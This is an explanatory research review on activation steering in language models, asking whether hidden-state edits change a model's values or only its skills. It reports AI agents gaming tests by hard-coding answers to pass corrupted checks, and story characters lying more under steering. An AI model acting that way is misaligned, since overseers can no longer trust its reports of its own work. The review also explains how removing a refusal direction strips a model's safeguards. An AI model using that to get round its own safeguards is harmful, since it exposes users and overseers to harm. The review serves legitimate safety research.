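# Does changing a language model's hidden states during inference shift its values or only its competence?

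## How hidden states are edited, and what counts as a value or a competence

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, passes them through a stack of layers, and predicts the next word or piece of a word. Developers who want different behaviour usually reword the prompt or train the model further, which changes its weights, the numbers set during training. They can also keep the weights unchanged and edit the intermediate numbers as they pass between layers. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, reviewed more than 130 papers on this and closely related methods, which researchers call representation engineering, activation engineering or activation steering. An edit made while the model runs, without changing the weights, is called an inference-time intervention.

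Early interventions mostly targeted sentiment, truthfulness or refusal, but newer ones also target skill. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to improve an open chat model's mathematics. It starts with 160 problems from MATH500, a standard set of 500, and pairs two written solutions to each: one from GPT-5.1, a stronger model, kept only if its final answer is right, and one that the chat model writes without intervention. Both solutions are run through the chat model, and its hidden states for the second are subtracted from those for the first. This gives a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers to add to the hidden states whenever the model runs. The method uses another 60 problems to choose where to add the vector and how strongly, and the remaining 280 to score the result. Two competition papers, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024, are then used to test whether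 any gain carries over to problems of a different kind. Other researchers train such a vector directly, as in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025).

If the score goes up, the developer knows that the model solves more problems, but can't tell from the score whether it still refuses to help with fraud, whether it misleads users more often, or whether it would pick different outcomes if offered a choice.

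### Layers, the residual stream and hidden states

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a starting vector. Every layer then does two things to that vector. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network, the MLP, processes each token's vector on its own. In the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, slightly simplified, with h for the vector of one token:

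after attention: h̃ = h + Attention(h and the vectors of earlier tokens)

after the MLP: h_next = h̃ + MLP(h̃)

Both steps add to what was already there. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is a hidden state, or activation. A hidden state in a mid-sized model holds several thousand numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

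Each layer adds its output to a running sum, so a vector that a developer adds halfway through the model stays in that sum, and every later layer takes it as input. The layers that help produce a refusal therefore receive a mathematics vector just as the layers that help with algebra do.

Most interventions assume the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states, and that how far a hidden state lies along that direction gives the concept's strength. Wehner and colleagues list other possible geometries, including fuzzy clusters, curved surfaces and circles. If one of these describes a concept better, a single vector will capture that concept only partly.

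### Finding a direction by difference in means

The commonest way to find a direction is also the simplest; *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) calls it the most widely used. Collect hidden states from examples that show the property and from examples that lack it, average each group, and subtract:

d = (mean of h over the positive examples) − (mean of h over the negative examples)

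Suppose a toy model has hidden states of only two numbers. Two correct solutions from the stronger model give the hidden states (1, 5) and (−1, 7), with mean (0, 6), and the toy model's own solutions give (2, 3) and (4, 1), with mean (3, 2). Subtracting the second mean from the first gives d = (−3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing d by its length gives the unit vector v = (−0.6, 0.8), which points in the same direction.

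*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists the main published methods: Activation Addition uses a single pair of prompts, Contrastive Activation Addition averages over many pairs, and Inference-Time Intervention, whose name is also used for the whole class of methods, works on individual attention heads. For refusal, Arditi and colleagues averaged over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They computed one candidate vector for each layer and each token position after the instruction, then used a further 32 examples of each kind to pick the best. The chosen vector is a refusal direction, meaning that removing it reduces refusals and adding it increases them. Speaking of a single refusal direction is a simplification, since according to *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), different kinds of refusal have different directions.

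Subtraction keeps every average difference between the two groups, including those the developer didn't intend. In the mathematics recipe, the positive examples are correct, but GPT-5.1 wrote them, with its own phrasing and habits of explanation. The negative examples are whatever the developer's model wrote, right or wrong. The vector therefore captures how GPT-5.1's style differs from that model's usual style as well as the difference in correctness, so it isn't limited to competence.

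### Addition, ablation and capping

A developer who has a unit vector v can edit a hidden state h with three basic operations. Each uses the dot product h·v, which measures how far h extends along v. If h = (2, 4), then h·v = 2 × (−0.6) + 4 × 0.8 = 2. In the toy example, the stronger model's solutions average 4.8 along v, and the model's own solutions average −0.2.

Addition shifts the hidden state by a chosen amount α:

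h′ = h + αv

With α = 3, the result is (2 − 1.8, 4 + 2.4) = (0.2, 6.4). Its component along v is 5, slightly above the stronger model's average. A negative α moves the hidden state in the opposite direction.

Directional ablation removes whatever part of the hidden state lies along v:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

Here that means subtracting 2v, which leaves (3.2, 2.4). Its dot product with v is 0.

Activation capping enforces a limit τ and otherwise does nothing. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, introduced it to hold a model near its default assistant character. Their formula sets a floor:

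h′ = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) works through the two cases. If h·v is already at or above τ, the minimum is 0 and the hidden state doesn't change. If h·v is below τ, the formula adds just enough of v to raise h·v to τ. With τ = 3, h·v in the example is 1 too low, so the hidden state becomes h + v = (1.4, 4.8). With τ = 1, it stays at (2, 4). Replacing min with max caps h·v at τ instead, so τ = 1 then gives (2.6, 3.2).

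Now suppose that this toy model has a refusal direction as well, and that it happens to lie along the first coordinate.

| Operation | New hidden state | Reach along v | Reach along the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Addition, α = 3 | (0.2, 6.4) | 5 | 0.2 |
| Directional ablation | (3.2, 2.4) | 0 | 3.2 |
| Capping, floor of 3 | (1.4, 4.8) | 3 | 1.4 |
| Capping, floor of 1 | (2, 4) | 2 | 2 |
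| Capping, ceiling of 1 | (2.6, 3.2) | 1 | 2.6 |

When the developer added a mathematics vector, the refusal component fell from 2 to 0.2 only because the two directions are not at right angles. This is a side effect, a change in a behaviour the intervention was not meant to change. A side effect on values is called value drift. If the refusal direction had been at right angles to v, none of the operations would have changed the refusal component at this layer. Later layers could still have changed it, because attention and the MLP respond to the whole vector rather than to each direction separately.

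The operations also differ in which hidden states they change and by how much. Addition moves every hidden state by the same distance, even when the model is answering a question that involves no mathematics. Ablation moves each hidden state by the size of its own component along the edited direction. Capping changes only the hidden states that fall outside the bounds.

Two papers that report "adding a vector" may have done different things. Arditi and colleagues add the raw difference of means, without normalizing its length, at every token in one layer, but they ablate at every layer. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) uses a unit vector and multiplies α by a factor that adjusts for differences in scale between layers. An α of 3 in one paper is therefore hardly comparable to an α of 3 in another. Setting a component to zero by ablation is not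 neutral either. The toy model's own solutions average −0.2 along v, and a variant called affine ablation sets the component to that negative-group average instead.

### Measuring competence

Competence here means how well a model does a task it is trying to do, measured by accuracy on tasks with right answers. For mathematics, Cai and colleagues extract the final answer and use a program to check whether it is equivalent to the reference. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that steers one safety behaviour and measures the others, uses expert-level multiple-choice questions from GPQA and simpler multiple-choice science questions from ARC-C.

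The words "trying to do" matter because a model that declines to answer a chemistry question scores zero on it without having forgotten any chemistry. An accuracy score can therefore fall because the model refuses more often, and someone has to read the answers marked wrong to tell whether that happened.

### Measuring values

For measurement, this report defines values as stable dispositions to choose some outcomes over others. A stable disposition has to hold across wordings and situations, so a single odd answer is not enough. The definition concerns behaviour and takes no position on whether a model has experiences or wants anything in the human sense. Four kinds of test serve as proxies for these dispositions.

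Refusal is the value most commonly tested. Researchers give the model harmful requests, with or without adversarial rewording, and report the attack success rate, which is the share it fulfils. Arditi and colleagues use two scores, one based on stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and the other on a separate classifier's judgement of whether the reply is harmful. If an edit reduces the model's replies to gibberish, they count as non-refusals on the first score and as safe on the second, so it helps to have both. The test should also include harmless requests, particularly ones that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Ong and colleagues include such prompts among their borderline requests to detect both too much and too little refusal.

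Tests of honesty are harder to classify as measuring values or competence. Siu and colleagues use TruthfulQA, in which the model chooses between a true statement and a plausible falsehood. A model that picks the falsehood may be misleading the user, or it may not know better, which would be a failure of competence. They also use a test they call sneaking, in which a user asks the model to reword an opinion and a judge model checks whether the reply has subtly changed it. This test comes closer to measuring honesty because the original opinion is in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to know it already.

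The same benchmark tests moral judgement with short dilemmas that have labelled answers. Here too, a correct answer shows that the model can identify what people call wrong, but doesn't show that it would act on that knowledge. Siu and colleagues also allow only 64 tokens and no reasoning beforehand, so their scores reflect a model's immediate answers.

Researchers usually measure a model's preferences by offering it two outcomes at a time, over many pairs, and inferring a ranking from its choices. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses economic games. It measures how many dollars the model shares in the Dictator Game, where one player divides a sum and the other has no say, and whether the model cooperates or defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The study also has a judge model rate how strongly each reply expresses a trait. Keeping the two measures apart is sensible, since a model can sound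 generous and share nothing. A changed choice may still come from a changed belief about what the options lead to rather than a changed preference between them.

### What a lost refusal can mean

If the developer runs these tests and the only difference is that the steered model now writes a scam email it used to refuse to write, at least three explanations fit.

An edited model may no longer recognize that a request is harmful, which is closer to a failure of competence than a change in values. Researchers could detect this failure by asking the model directly whether the request is harmful, or by using a probe, a simple classifier trained on hidden states to test what information they contain.

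Alternatively, the model may detect the harm as well as before but give it less weight, which is value drift in the full sense. In that case, the change should appear even when there is nothing to refuse, such as in a choice between a larger gain for the user and a smaller one that spares a stranger from harm.

The remaining possibility is that recognition and weighting are both intact and the model has lost only its tendency to open a reply with an apology and a refusal. Its answers to dilemmas and its pairwise choices would then look the same as before.

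The attack success rate could rise by the same amount in all three cases. It could also rise because any change of that size disrupts the model, regardless of direction. Researchers check for this with a random-direction control, which repeats the intervention using a random vector of equal length. The difference between the three cases matters in practice because a filter on incoming requests would help a model that has lost only its tendency to refuse, but would do little about a model that weighs harm differently while carrying out a long, unobjectionable task.

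Researchers have interpreted this evidence in three ways, and each may be right about some interventions. The first is that competence and values are separable enough for a careful edit to change one without changing the other, as Lu and colleagues try to do with capping. The second is that the two share mechanisms, so an edit learned from harmless data for a useful purpose can still weaken safety behaviour, as *Steering Externalities* (2026) argues. The third is that only the threshold for refusing moves, while the model still represents harm. *Minionese* (2026) describes this possibility in its summary of work on separate directions for harmfulness and refusal.

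## Interventions that aim to improve reasoning, and what they change inside the model

Which of these views fits a given edit depends partly on what the edit does inside the model. The many published interventions that aim to improve reasoning do quite different things. One makes a model double-check itself more often, while another gets a good part of its gain from changing the first word of the answer. A vector that only changes the opening word has no obvious way to affect a model's preferences, although it could easily affect whether the model refuses.

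### Vectors for single reasoning habits

Reasoning models often express uncertainty, test an idea on an example, or abandon an approach and go back. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for a hidden-state direction behind each of these habits in three small models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1.

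The researchers had the models write out their reasoning on 500 tasks in ten categories, including logic, probability and lateral thinking. GPT-4o then labelled the passages that showed each habit. To get a backtracking vector, the researchers averaged the hidden states over the backtracking passages and subtracted the average over the whole dataset. They included the token just before each passage because that is where the model switches to another line of thought. This is the difference in means again, but the negative group is the whole dataset instead of only the text without backtracking. They then rescaled the vector to the average length of the hidden states at that layer, so adding it changes the hidden state substantially.

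Each layer yields a candidate vector. Venhoff and colleagues estimated how much each candidate would shift the model's next-token prediction at the start of a backtracking passage, then picked a layer with a large estimated shift, usually around the middle of the model. On 50 new tasks, adding the vectors made the models backtrack, hedge and test examples more often, and subtracting them had the opposite effect. The reported frequencies of these behaviors don't show whether the answers improved.

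*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) uses such vectors to improve the competence of a base model, meaning one without reasoning training. The base model writes the text, while a classifier reads the hidden states of a separate reasoning model to decide when each reasoning habit is needed. The researchers then add the matching vector to the base model's hidden state. They train the vectors on the tokens where the two models disagree, so that adding a vector makes the base model predict what the reasoning model would have written. If the combination performs as well as the reasoning model, then reasoning training has mostly taught the model when to use skills it already had.

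### Vectors trained by reinforcement learning

A developer can also do without labelled examples and train the vectors directly on results. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, placed one vector after every layer and froze all the original weights. The model then attempts each mathematics problem several times, and a program gives an attempt a reward of 1 if the boxed final answer is right and 0 otherwise. *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, from the same group, gives the update rule:

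∇J = average of (r − b) × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes solution y to problem x, r is the reward, and b is a baseline, roughly the average reward on that problem. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, b is about 0.25, so a right attempt counts for +0.75 and a wrong one for −0.25. Training changes the vectors so that right attempts become more probable and wrong ones less probable. In a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, the vectors contain only about 100,000 numbers to train.

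| Model and test | Unsteered | Steered | Fully trained | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K (grade-school problems) | 0.6% | 73.8% | 78.9% | Sinii and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | 66.0% | 87.2% | 87.2% | Sinii and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH | 32.5% | 50.8% | 52.4% | Sinii and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, six mathematics tests | 14.3% | 42.9% | 43.8% | *Small Vectors, Big Effects* |
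| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, six mathematics tests | 11.7% | 25.8% | 26.4% | *Small Vectors, Big Effects* |

The steered models score close to the fully trained ones, but some of the starting scores are low enough to exaggerate the gains of both. The small base model scores 0.6% on grade-school problems, probably because it seldom puts its answer in a box, as the scoring requires, and not because it can't do the arithmetic. Sampling also lowered the baselines in the six-test averages, for which the models picked each next token at random according to its probability. When the unsteered models always take the most probable token instead, they score 24.8% and 21.5%, which cuts the vectors' gains to about 18 points for Qwen and 4 for Llama.

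*Small Vectors, Big Effects* also examines how the vectors work by training one layer's vector at a time. The last layer's vector has no later layers to act on, so it directly affects only the next token's probabilities. In Qwen, it mostly makes the answer start with "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt raises the unsteered model's score by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector. In Llama, the vector favours "Step" as the opening, and the effect is weaker.

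The vector in Qwen's second-to-last layer acts partly on the output and partly through the final layer's MLP, and it hardly changes which tokens the model attends to. It makes the model more likely to write words about procedure, such as "calculations" instead of "solution", and symbols that start a new line or a comment in code. Vectors in the middle layers perform best, reaching about 40% in Qwen, but the study does not establish how they work.

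Refusals also usually start at the first word of a response. *Steering Externalities* found that steering vectors for compliance and for a data format weakened refusal, even though neither was learned from harmful requests.

The trained vectors sometimes work in related models. Vectors trained on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen base model give the chat version 94% of the gain it gets from its own vectors. In the 7-billion-parameter family, however, vectors trained on the mathematics model make the chat model worse. A developer could train vectors on a base model, which has had no chat training and has little refusal behaviour to disturb, and then add them to a chat model that does refuse.

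### Confidence and backtracking

More double-checking doesn't necessarily help. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, counted how often three reasoning models with 32 billion weights each proposed an answer while thinking. In 84% to 89% of the chains of thought, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but did so five to nine times on average.

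The researchers looked for a direction that affects when a model stops. At each proposal, they appended the start of a sentence in which the model rates its confidence from 0 to 9, then computed the expected rating from the probabilities of the digits. They split the proposals at the median rating, drew 100 from each half and took the difference between the two groups' mean hidden states. Adding this vector raises the model's stated confidence and makes it less likely to backtrack.

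They also built a vector from the difference between final proposals and earlier ones. It changes backtracking about as well as the confidence vector does but has much less effect on stated confidence. The two vectors are nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.028 around the layers where the confidence vector works best. Since nearly perpendicular vectors can have similar effects on a behaviour, a small cosine between a reasoning vector and a refusal direction would not prove that the reasoning vector does not affect refusal.

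Light confidence steering from the first token shortened responses by 8% to 20% and lowered average accuracy over five benchmarks by 0.4 to 2.3 points. The loss was larger on hard problems. On the AIME 2026 competition, Olmo 3 fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, a difference of about 6 attempts in 120. When steering started after 5,000 tokens, all three models' average accuracy was within a point of their unsteered scores, although the model distilled from DeepSeek R1 lost 5 points on AIME.

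Steering barely changed accuracy, but it did change how certain the models said they were. On one AIME problem, unsteered Olmo 3 wrote that it could find nothing better than 107, then began to doubt that answer. With steering, it wrote that it had consistently arrived at 107, and it stopped there. The answer was correct, but a model that sounds more certain without being right more often gives its user worse information. Steering may therefore affect honesty as a side effect, and the main results don't test how well stated confidence matches accuracy under steering.

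### Edits to latent reasoning

So far the reasoning has been text that a person can read. Some models instead carry part of it in hidden states, which researchers call latent reasoning. In a common version, the model skips the choice of a word, and the last layer's hidden state at one position becomes the input at the next:

ordinary step: input at t = vector for the token just written

latent step: input at t = final hidden state at t − 1

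An intervention can replace or adjust that hidden state before it re-enters the model. Yang, Chen and colleagues (*Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence*, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to switch in and out of latent steps. Their best version solves 79.3% of MATH-500, compared with 80.6% for the same base model trained to write out all its reasoning. To test whether the latent steps matter, they reran problems that a model from a similar training run had solved with at least one latent step, using different inputs at those steps.

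| Input at each latent step | Accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own hidden state | 100% | 0 |
| A random vector of the same length | 90.5% | −9.5 |
| None, because the model skips the step | 81.0% | −19.0 |
| A vector of zeros | 33.3% | −66.7 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the specific hidden state is causally important, but their result with random vectors suggests otherwise. If the answer depended on what the state contained, replacing it with random numbers should do about as much damage as replacing it with zeros, yet with random numbers the model still solves nine problems in ten. More likely, the model performs badly with a vector of zeros because that input is quite unlike those it had in training. The test set may also be very small. Accuracies of 90.5% (random vectors), 81.0% (skipping) and 33.3% (zeros) are what 19, 17 and 7 right answers out of 21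 would give, in which case random vectors and skipping differ by two problems.

*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests edits meant to improve a model's latent states. One method learns a linear map from latent states to the hidden states at the end of written reasoning steps. It then turns the average of the last two latent states partway towards the map's output for that average. This raised an 8-billion-weight Qwen model's accuracy on GSM8K from 50.4% to 51.9%, or about 20 more of the 1,319 problems. Gains across all the paper's methods, models and benchmarks range from 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points. The largest comes from moving the state in the direction that makes the correct answer more probable, which, as the paper describes it, requires knowing the answer. Removing all the latent vectors changed only 10.7% of answers, which limits how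 much editing them could help.

Some hidden states from written reasoning seem to hold enough information to lead a model to the right answer. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) ran each GSM8K problem twice, once with step-by-step reasoning and once with an instruction to give only the answer. They then copied the hidden state of a single token from the reasoning run into the last prompt position of the answer-only run. Llama 3.1 8B solves 84.6% of the problems with reasoning and 8.7% without it. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one copied state led to the right answer.

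A developer couldn't achieve that last accuracy, because nobody knows beforehand which of the many possible copies will work. An average copy succeeded 20% to 31% of the time, depending on the depth of the layer. But the content of the copied states did matter here. When the researchers replaced the successful states with random vectors of equal length, only 20.7% of the copies still worked.

It is less clear what that content was. States taken from verbs and names worked better than states taken from numbers and operators, and they more often led the model to write out its reasoning. Some of these copies may have overridden the instruction not to show steps, and the model then solved the problem in the usual way. In that case, the edit changed whether the model followed that instruction but did not improve its arithmetic.

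### What a better answer shows

A steered model may reach the right answer because the edit improved an intermediate result or because it made the right words more likely. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) proposes testing whether later steps follow correctly from the edited value. If they don't, the edit hasn't changed what the model computes from.

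The researchers first trained 7-billion-parameter models on a task where the correct behaviour is known exactly: following a sequence of moves and writing down the state after each one. Part of the state depends only on which moves have occurred, and one bit depends on their order. The researchers flipped that bit in the hidden state without changing the written text. A model that computes from the hidden bit should then apply the next move to the flipped value. In the main experiment, the model did so in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% when the edit used random directions. When the researchers changed the next move, the model's next state changed to match, which would not happen if the edit only pushed the model towards one fixed answer.

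They then tested function vectors, a common kind of steering vector that averages the output of selected attention heads while a model does a task from examples. An obvious explanation of why these vectors work is that they recreate the hidden state the model has when it does the task unaided. Shih and colleagues call this the correspondence hypothesis. To test it, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer showed the task, and tried to restore the right answer with different edits. They scored each edit against a reference in which they copied the hidden states from the correct prompt into the chosen layer and every later one:

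E = (average gain from the edit) / (average gain from the reference)

The gain is the increase in the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one. An edit that does nothing scores 0, and one that does as well as the reference scores 1.

| Edit | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the correct hidden state at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Add the function vector, scaled to the natural difference | 0.007 | 0.017 |
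| Add the function vector at its working strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |

Copying the correct state didn't work, and neither did a vector no longer than the natural difference between the two prompts' hidden states, though both should have worked if the hypothesis held. The vector that worked was 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. The effect was specific to the intended direction in Llama but not in Qwen, where other vectors of the same length, including one for a different task, scored 0.61 to 0.67.

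The experiment covers one task and one layer per model, and it would miss a state spread over several tokens or layers. It also didn't include any vector for reasoning. A trained mathematics vector may change an intermediate result, but a higher score alone doesn't show that it does.

The vector's length also matters for values. Adding a vector shifts the hidden state along any other direction by the vector's length times the cosine of the angle between them. If the cosine between the Qwen vector and a refusal direction were 0.05, nearly a right angle, adding the vector at its natural length of 2.74 would move the refusal component by 0.14. At the working length of 210.8, the component would move by 10.5, almost four times the natural difference between the prompts. The same caution applies to the habit vectors that Venhoff and colleagues scaled to the length of an average hidden state.

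### Whether anyone measured values

The main results of these studies contain no test of refusal or preferences, and only one comes near honesty.

| Study | What the main results measure | Refusal, honesty or preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | Frequency of each reasoning habit | None |
| Sinii and colleagues | Accuracy on GSM8K and MATH | None |
| *Small Vectors, Big Effects* | Accuracy on six mathematics tests | None |
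| Cheng and colleagues | Accuracy, response length, backtracking | Stated confidence only |
| Yang and colleagues | Accuracy on MATH-500 and GSM8K | None |
| Chang and colleagues | Accuracy on mathematics and commonsense questions | None |
| Mehrafarin and colleagues | Right answers on GSM8K | None |
| Shih and colleagues | State tracking, tense change, translation | None |

Two related papers do measure values, but neither tests whether an intervention meant to improve reasoning also changes them. *Steer2Edit* (2026), which turns steering vectors into edits of individual model components, scores its safety edits on refusal, its truthfulness edits on truthfulness, and its edits for shorter reasoning on accuracy and length. *Chain of Risk* (2026) steers reasoning models and checks both the chain of thought and the answer for safety, but its vectors are meant to improve safety.

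A short search of preprints found no study that measured refusal or truthfulness as a side effect of steering a model's reasoning, though a fuller search might find one. The search did not cover preferences.

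## The view that competence and values can be moved separately

Without direct measurements of refusal after reasoning edits, the case for separate effects rests on experiments that deliberately changed either competence or values and then checked the other. The strongest form of this argument is what neuropsychologists call a double dissociation. Suppose a patient can no longer speak after an injury but can still do arithmetic. That alone proves little, because speech may simply be more fragile. If a second patient, injured elsewhere, can speak but can no longer add, fragility can't explain both cases, and the two abilities must depend on at least partly different things.

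For language models, the argument needs one edit that changes values while competence holds, and another that changes competence while values hold.

Changing a model's hidden states does seem to impair some competences with little effect on others. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) gave six models 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they estimated which 0.1% of the MLP neurons mattered most, then replaced those neurons' activations with those from a slightly altered problem that has a different answer. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains. The difference was largest for language neurons (20.4% against less than 0.5%) and much smaller for social ones (7.9% against 2.0%). Even the social tasks, such as working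 out that someone is angry, have right answers, so all four domains test competence. The study therefore doesn't show whether values can be changed separately from competence.

### Removing refusal and keeping skill

The best-known evidence comes from Arditi and colleagues, who in 2024 found a refusal direction in each of 13 open chat models, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. When they removed that direction at every layer, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests largely stopped refusing. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

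To measure competence, they tested a permanent version of the edit that is mathematically equivalent to the ablation. These are the changes, in percentage points, for the largest model of each family:

| Model | MMLU (general knowledge) | ARC (science) | GSM8K (mathematics) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
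| Llama 3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

The changes in the first three columns scatter around zero, while the TruthfulQA score falls in every row. Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA includes questions on misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the topics that chat models refuse. The edit may have made the models slightly less truthful, or it may only have changed how they handle sensitive topics.

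The separation is partly a result of how the researchers chose the direction. They searched many candidates for one that controlled refusal and otherwise changed the model's behaviour as little as possible. They describe the result as an existence proof, which seems right. They also leave open what the direction represents, and say it could be "harm" or "danger". If so, the edit would have removed some of the model's understanding of what is dangerous, and none of the four tests measures that competence.

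The edit did not always remove all of a model's tendency to refuse. On 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the edited Llama 2 70B fulfilled 62.9% without its default system prompt but only 4.4% with it. Llama 2 evidently kept some tendency to refuse, and the prompt was enough to bring it out. For Qwen 72B, the prompt made almost no difference. None of the 13 models had reasoning training. The side effects of removing refusal from models that do have it are covered with the evidence on written reasoning.

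### Capping the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues instead tried to make models safer. They had three models answer 240 questions as each of 275 characters, from an editor to a ghost, and also as themselves. They then took the average hidden state of the ordinary answers, subtracted the average for answers given fully in character, and called the result the Assistant Axis. When a model's hidden state is far along this axis, the model is behaving as its default assistant.

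Capping then keeps each hidden state's component along this axis from falling below a floor, τ. Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of that component over 912,000 ordinary and role-play responses. They say the model's ordinary responses average roughly this value. That suggests they count percentiles from the Assistant end, because the axis is defined so that ordinary responses lie further along it than role-play on average. Anyone repeating the experiment should check this, since a floor at the wrong end would rarely take effect.

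Capping a single layer did too little. The best settings covered layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers tested these settings on 1,100 prompts that assign the model a character likely to comply with a harmful request, and capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60%. Without capping, such prompts had drawn harmful responses between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% cut would still leave about 26% to 35% of responses harmful.

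The researchers tested competence with 541 instruction-following problems from IFEval, 1,400 knowledge questions from MMLU Pro, 1,000 mathematics problems from GSM8K and 171 items from EQ-Bench, which tests emotional intelligence. Performance didn't fall, and under some settings it rose slightly. However, they had tried many combinations of layers and thresholds, summed the changes on these four tests, and chosen the setting with the best trade-off. A setting chosen this way will usually look a little better on the tests used to select it than on new ones. They also switched off Qwen's thinking mode. None of the four tests measures how well a model plays a character, the skill that capping is most likely to damage.

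Capping seems to affect more than refusal. In one simulated conversation, a user came to believe that they were developing a new theory of AI sentience. The uncapped Qwen encouraged the belief, even after the user mentioned that relatives were worried. With capping, it hedged and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. There was no harmful request to refuse, so a different refusal threshold wouldn't easily explain the change. However, capping only keeps the model in the character that has its usual values, which is narrower than being able to change those values at will.

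### Capping hidden states during reasoning

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) intervened while a model was reasoning, which neither of these experiments did. The model, Qwen3.5-27B, worked as a coding agent for up to 120 turns at a time. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the task's designers wanted. The test problems come from ImpossibleBench, which corrupts a program's automatic checks so that an agent can pass them only by cheating, for instance by hard-coding the answers that the faulty checks accept. An honest agent submits a program that follows the instructions and fails the checks. Since the agent can do either, its choice is evidence about its values, while the uncorrupted versions of the same problems measure its competence.

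The main direction contrasts passages where the model commits to cheating with passages where it declines to. The researchers capped the component along this direction at layer 35 on every reasoning token, instead of setting a floor as before. They also trained vectors to make honest statements more likely and cheating ones less likely. Another direction points towards reasoning that cites written rules against hacking, and they set a floor on the component along it to get more of that reasoning. Each percentage below comes from 60 runs, two on each of 30 problems.

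| Setting | Cheats on impossible problems | Submits honestly | Solves ordinary problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Hacking direction, ceiling at 0 | 10% | 67% | 75% |
| Hacking direction, ceiling at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Hacking direction, ceiling at −16 | 0% | 85% | 73% |
| Trained vector, ceiling at −8 | 2% | 75% | 63% |
| Trained vector, added at strength 16 | 0% | 92% | 82% |
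| Rule-citing direction, floor at 16.5 | 10% | 58% | 73% |
| Written rules in the prompt, no edit | 2% | 78% | 77% |

Capping the hacking direction nearly ended the cheating without visibly reducing ordinary problem solving. With the ceiling on the trained vector, the solve rate fell from 75% to 63%, but that is a difference of seven runs and the 90% confidence intervals overlap (65% to 83% and 53% to 73%), so the drop may be chance. The apparent gain to 82% may be chance too, since it disappears at a slightly higher strength. With so few runs, the experiment could easily miss a real loss of five points. The floor reduced cheating without increasing honest submissions, and the share of runs that ended in neither rose from 13% to 32%.

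The side effects were easier to see outside coding. On 309 ordinary-language prompts, the strongest trained vector cut hacking from 42% to 6% but raised the share of broken answers from 4% to 11%. Subtracting the simpler hacking direction cut hacking only to 28%, but only 1% of answers were broken.

It is also unclear how much of this is a change in values. The model tends to decline a hack just before it submits its work, so steering it away from hacking also steers it towards finishing. Some runs may have stayed honest because the model stopped sooner. But in short stories where a character faces an awkward question, steering towards hacking along the same direction made the characters lie more, and steering away made them lie somewhat less. A tendency to finish sooner wouldn't obviously explain that. The direction seems to represent something broader than cheating on tests, which supports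 the view that values can be moved separately from competence, but not that one value can be moved separately from another.

### How much competence a change in values costs

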